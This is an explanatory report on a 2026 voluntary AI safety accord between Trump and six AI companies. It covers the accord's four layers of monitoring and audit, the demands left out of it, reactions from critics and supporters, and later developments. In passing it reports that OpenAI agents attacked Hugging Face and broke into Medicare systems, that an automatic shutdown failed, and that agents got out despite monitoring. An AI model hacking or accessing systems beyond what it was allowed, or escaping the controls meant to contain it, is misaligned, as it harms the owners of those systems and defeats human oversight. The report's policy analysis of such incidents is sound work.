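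## How much of the debate reached the accord?

In the accord, Trump and the six companies agreed on closer checks of frontier models. The accord does not include slower development, the demand that had started the argument.

### The signing

The meeting began as a closed-door lunch and ended on the White House driveway, where Trump answered reporters' questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

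Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a natural person to send because he and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The text he signed doesn't mention slowing down, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a slower pace on CNBC the same day. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," he said.

Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella had indicated agreement with Amodei two weeks earlier. The signatories included Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, even though the accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models.

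Trump also said that the executives would do more for people living near data centres, for instance by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Those promises are not among the steps in the accord.

### What the companies promised

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social late that Tuesday. The text fills one page, though Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two by including the signature page. Some coverage calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

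A company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** Its members find out whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether colleagues have fixed the problems they found.
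3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they report.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. After Enron collapsed, Congress backed this arrangement with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which set rules for audit committees and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The AI companies have adopted the structure without a comparable law or public inspectors. Karpf's worry about evaluators paid by the companies therefore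 applies to the third layer too.

The promise about unintended hacking is the part of the accord that most clearly reflects the summer's incidents. It is usefully broad, because "access" covers more than breaking in. An agent that reads a government database with somebody else's developer key has arguably gained unintended access, even if it has hacked nothing. Companies can still run hacking tests on purpose, because the promise covers only "unintended" access.

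Two of the other layers match failures at OpenAI. An internal checking team ought to test controls like the automatic shutdown that failed on 20 September before they are needed. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring took their concern to executives who had a release schedule to keep. A committee of independent directors would have no such schedule, but it would hear the warning only if someone who reports to it passed the warning on. The first layer would have added less, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

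The companies included cyber and biological risks in the accord, two of the four risks on Amodei's June list. The accord also covers monitoring a model's alignment, which partly addresses a third, loss of control. It does not name the fourth, automated AI research, which was one of the two developments that led Amodei to ask for a slower pace in September.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The published descriptions of the text also include no deadline for setting up the layers, no test for which models count as frontier, and no rule about who chooses and pays the outside auditor.

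One sentence leaves room for something stricter but commits nobody to it: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* takes this to mean that the administration is considering whether to give the agreement legal force. That seems too hopeful, since Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### The demands and the text

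The table sets the accord beside the main demands that people had made by 29 September.

| Demand | Who had made it | In the accord? | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls against unintended hacking | OpenAI employees, who wanted better monitoring and security during tests | Included | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an internal team to check it |
| Outside audit | Amodei, in June | Included | An independent auditor or evaluator, but with no power to block a model |
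| Embedded evaluators | Amodei; Altman promised to admit them | Partly included | An outside evaluator, but no promise of access like an employee's |
| Disclosure of incidents | Amodei, in June | Absent | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| Common safety standards | Amodei and Pachocki | Partly included | Regular meetings to establish them |
| Slower development | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Absent | Nothing |
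| Work with China | Amodei and Altman | Absent | Nothing |
| Binding federal rules | Amodei, in June; several members of Congress | Absent | A remark that laws may make sense later |

Amodei would probably rate the third row more generously. He had asked for embedded evaluators, and in November he wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry." Both arrangements bring in outsiders, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls may visit once a year and read what the company provides. An embedded evaluator would be in the building when an alarm went off. The accord allows either, so a company can choose an auditor and avoid having evaluators on site.

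The accord's failure to require companies to disclose incidents is harder to excuse, because it was signed five days after Albanese announced the Medicare break-in. OpenAI had known about the break-in for four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. A company could comply fully with the accord and still delay that long, since its report would go to its own directors. It would also have duties under Californian and European law, but OpenAI's conduct over the summer had already shown that those laws had large gaps.

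On China, the US and Chinese governments had gone slightly further than the companies did. At their summit the week before, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which Amodei later praised as an incident-reporting hotline. On the day of the signing, Trump played down even that, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Leaving out pacing probably made the accord possible. Neither Trump nor Huang was likely to sign a limit on the speed of development. Amodei wanted such a limit but had always said that the whole industry would need to take part. Without it in the text, he could join Trump in signing the accord and pursue his main demand elsewhere.

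### What the signatories and their critics made of it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but his fuller explanation was more about the companies' financial interests than about morality. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, adding that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

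Under the accord, each company polices itself with help from an outsider, and none of the four layers lets one firm inspect another. The regular meetings could put some pressure on the firms if a company that lagged behind had to explain itself to its rivals. Johnson, standing with Trump, called the document "a statement of principles" containing voluntary commitments.

Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. He had told them to do something close to this on 13 September. Basu judged that Sacks was treating the matter as settled.

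Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called the accord a start and said that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". The companies and Sacks could therefore agree on the whole text and still disagree about whether anything should follow it.

Outside critics criticised the accord's wording and its reliance on good faith. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking and expected its consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The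 public seemed to share some of this distrust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good.

The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. This may be the most damaging point, though Rugaber and colleagues mention it only briefly. OpenAI had monitoring, a security team and a published incident procedure when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If a company had most of the first layer in place and its agents still got out, promising that layer changes little. The accord's value then depends on the other three layers, and on whether the people in them can overrule a release schedule.

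Pascal and Sacks both emphasize liability, but Sacks would rely on it instead of new rules, while Pascal wants both. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may soon test how far liability extends. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought the case in San Francisco. According to Duball, they allege that OpenAI broke California's computer-fraud law and argue that it cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

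Such lawsuits could affect the accord, because an auditor's report that a company ignored would help a plaintiff. That gives companies a reason to act on what their auditors find, but also a reason to prefer auditors who write little down.

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of the models. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency Karpf wanted to use. The commission can act against firms that mislead consumers, so it might be able to pursue a company that signed the accord and then ignored it.

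### The case for a voluntary pact

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Critics of self-policing tend to overlook safety innovation. The methods that worked best in Anthropic's sandbox tests were only months old by the end of the year, so a detailed law written in 2025 could not have required them.

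On 13 October, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). Londono called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The best defence of the accord is that the realistic alternative in late September was nothing, because the House was about to leave until after the election and Trump opposed new rules. A voluntary pact could begin at once and show which kinds of audit find real problems before Congress makes any compulsory. Amodei had used a version of this argument before June.

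Amodei's November essay describes how voluntary practices might spread without a law. Anthropic tells new researchers to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. The accord could strengthen this effect, because a researcher with several offers could ask each company how far it has got with the same four layers.

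But this kind of pressure works only if outsiders can see which companies are keeping the promise. The signatories agreed to report to their own boards, so candidates, customers and journalists have to rely on what each company chooses to reveal. The defence would be much stronger if the companies had also agreed to publish their auditors' conclusions.

### The board and the four layers since September

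Trump suggested on the day that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times reported more cautiously that he was considering a ten-person board and that he named no members. He also planned to consult the industry before choosing an official to oversee the agreement. This gave the companies some influence over who would oversee them, though such consultation is common.

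Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, his new AI czar. Carter (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026) describes its purpose as leading American AI efforts.

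It is unclear whether the Force replaced the planned board, but by early December there was no public sign of a separate board with ten named members. If the Force did replace it, the board's role has changed, because a group that leads the national effort has an interest in moving quickly, and its best-known members serve a president who had refused to slow down.

The evidence that companies have built the four layers is patchy, and most of it concerns the third. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside groups as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though he had promised that before the accord. OpenAI's new safeguards for training fit the description of the first layer, but the company built them in response to its own failures.

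Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have given no comparable public account. They may have done more than they have announced, and some may already have had suitable controls or board committees. The accord does not require them to disclose this, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have done the work.

Several of the signatories have since made further promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms that had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles by 4 December. These ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. Microsoft, one of the companies missing from the White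 House list, signed these principles, but they are voluntary too.

Some campaigners were no longer waiting for AI companies to act. *AISN #83*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That demand goes well beyond the accord, whose two most complete omissions were international agreement and a slowdown.

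### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, is an early outline for legislation with five principles. Three of them cover risk assessment, tests and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. These overlap with the accord and would turn parts of it into law. The accord has no counterpart to the other two, which call for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for frontier development generally.

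He also became more specific. In June he had wanted the government to have the power to block releases, and now he wanted it to have the power to block risky training. After training a much more capable model, a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The 14 days he offered on Anthropic's behalf are less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed for everyone. This is consistent with his view that a company acting alone can accept only a short delay, but it also shows how much more he thinks the industry should slow down than Anthropic will by itself.

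He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI also asked for more than it had agreed to. The accord Brockman signed in September set no limits, but in November he backed Altman's call for limits on capability.

Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made in September. The charge fits some of the principles better than others. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same however many customers a company has, so they are a greater burden on newcomers. Anthropic already does much of this work, and the expense would be minor for it. Congress could answer the objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, since any company with enough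 money to train one could afford an auditor.

The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. A compulsory wait of two or three months would repeatedly interrupt the AI-driven research that Anthropic's business plan depends on. Anthropic might keep its lead, since its rivals would face the same interruptions, but the rule would still delay the products it needs to pay for its computing commitments. A firm that wanted only protection from newcomers could have asked for a rule that disrupted its own business much less.
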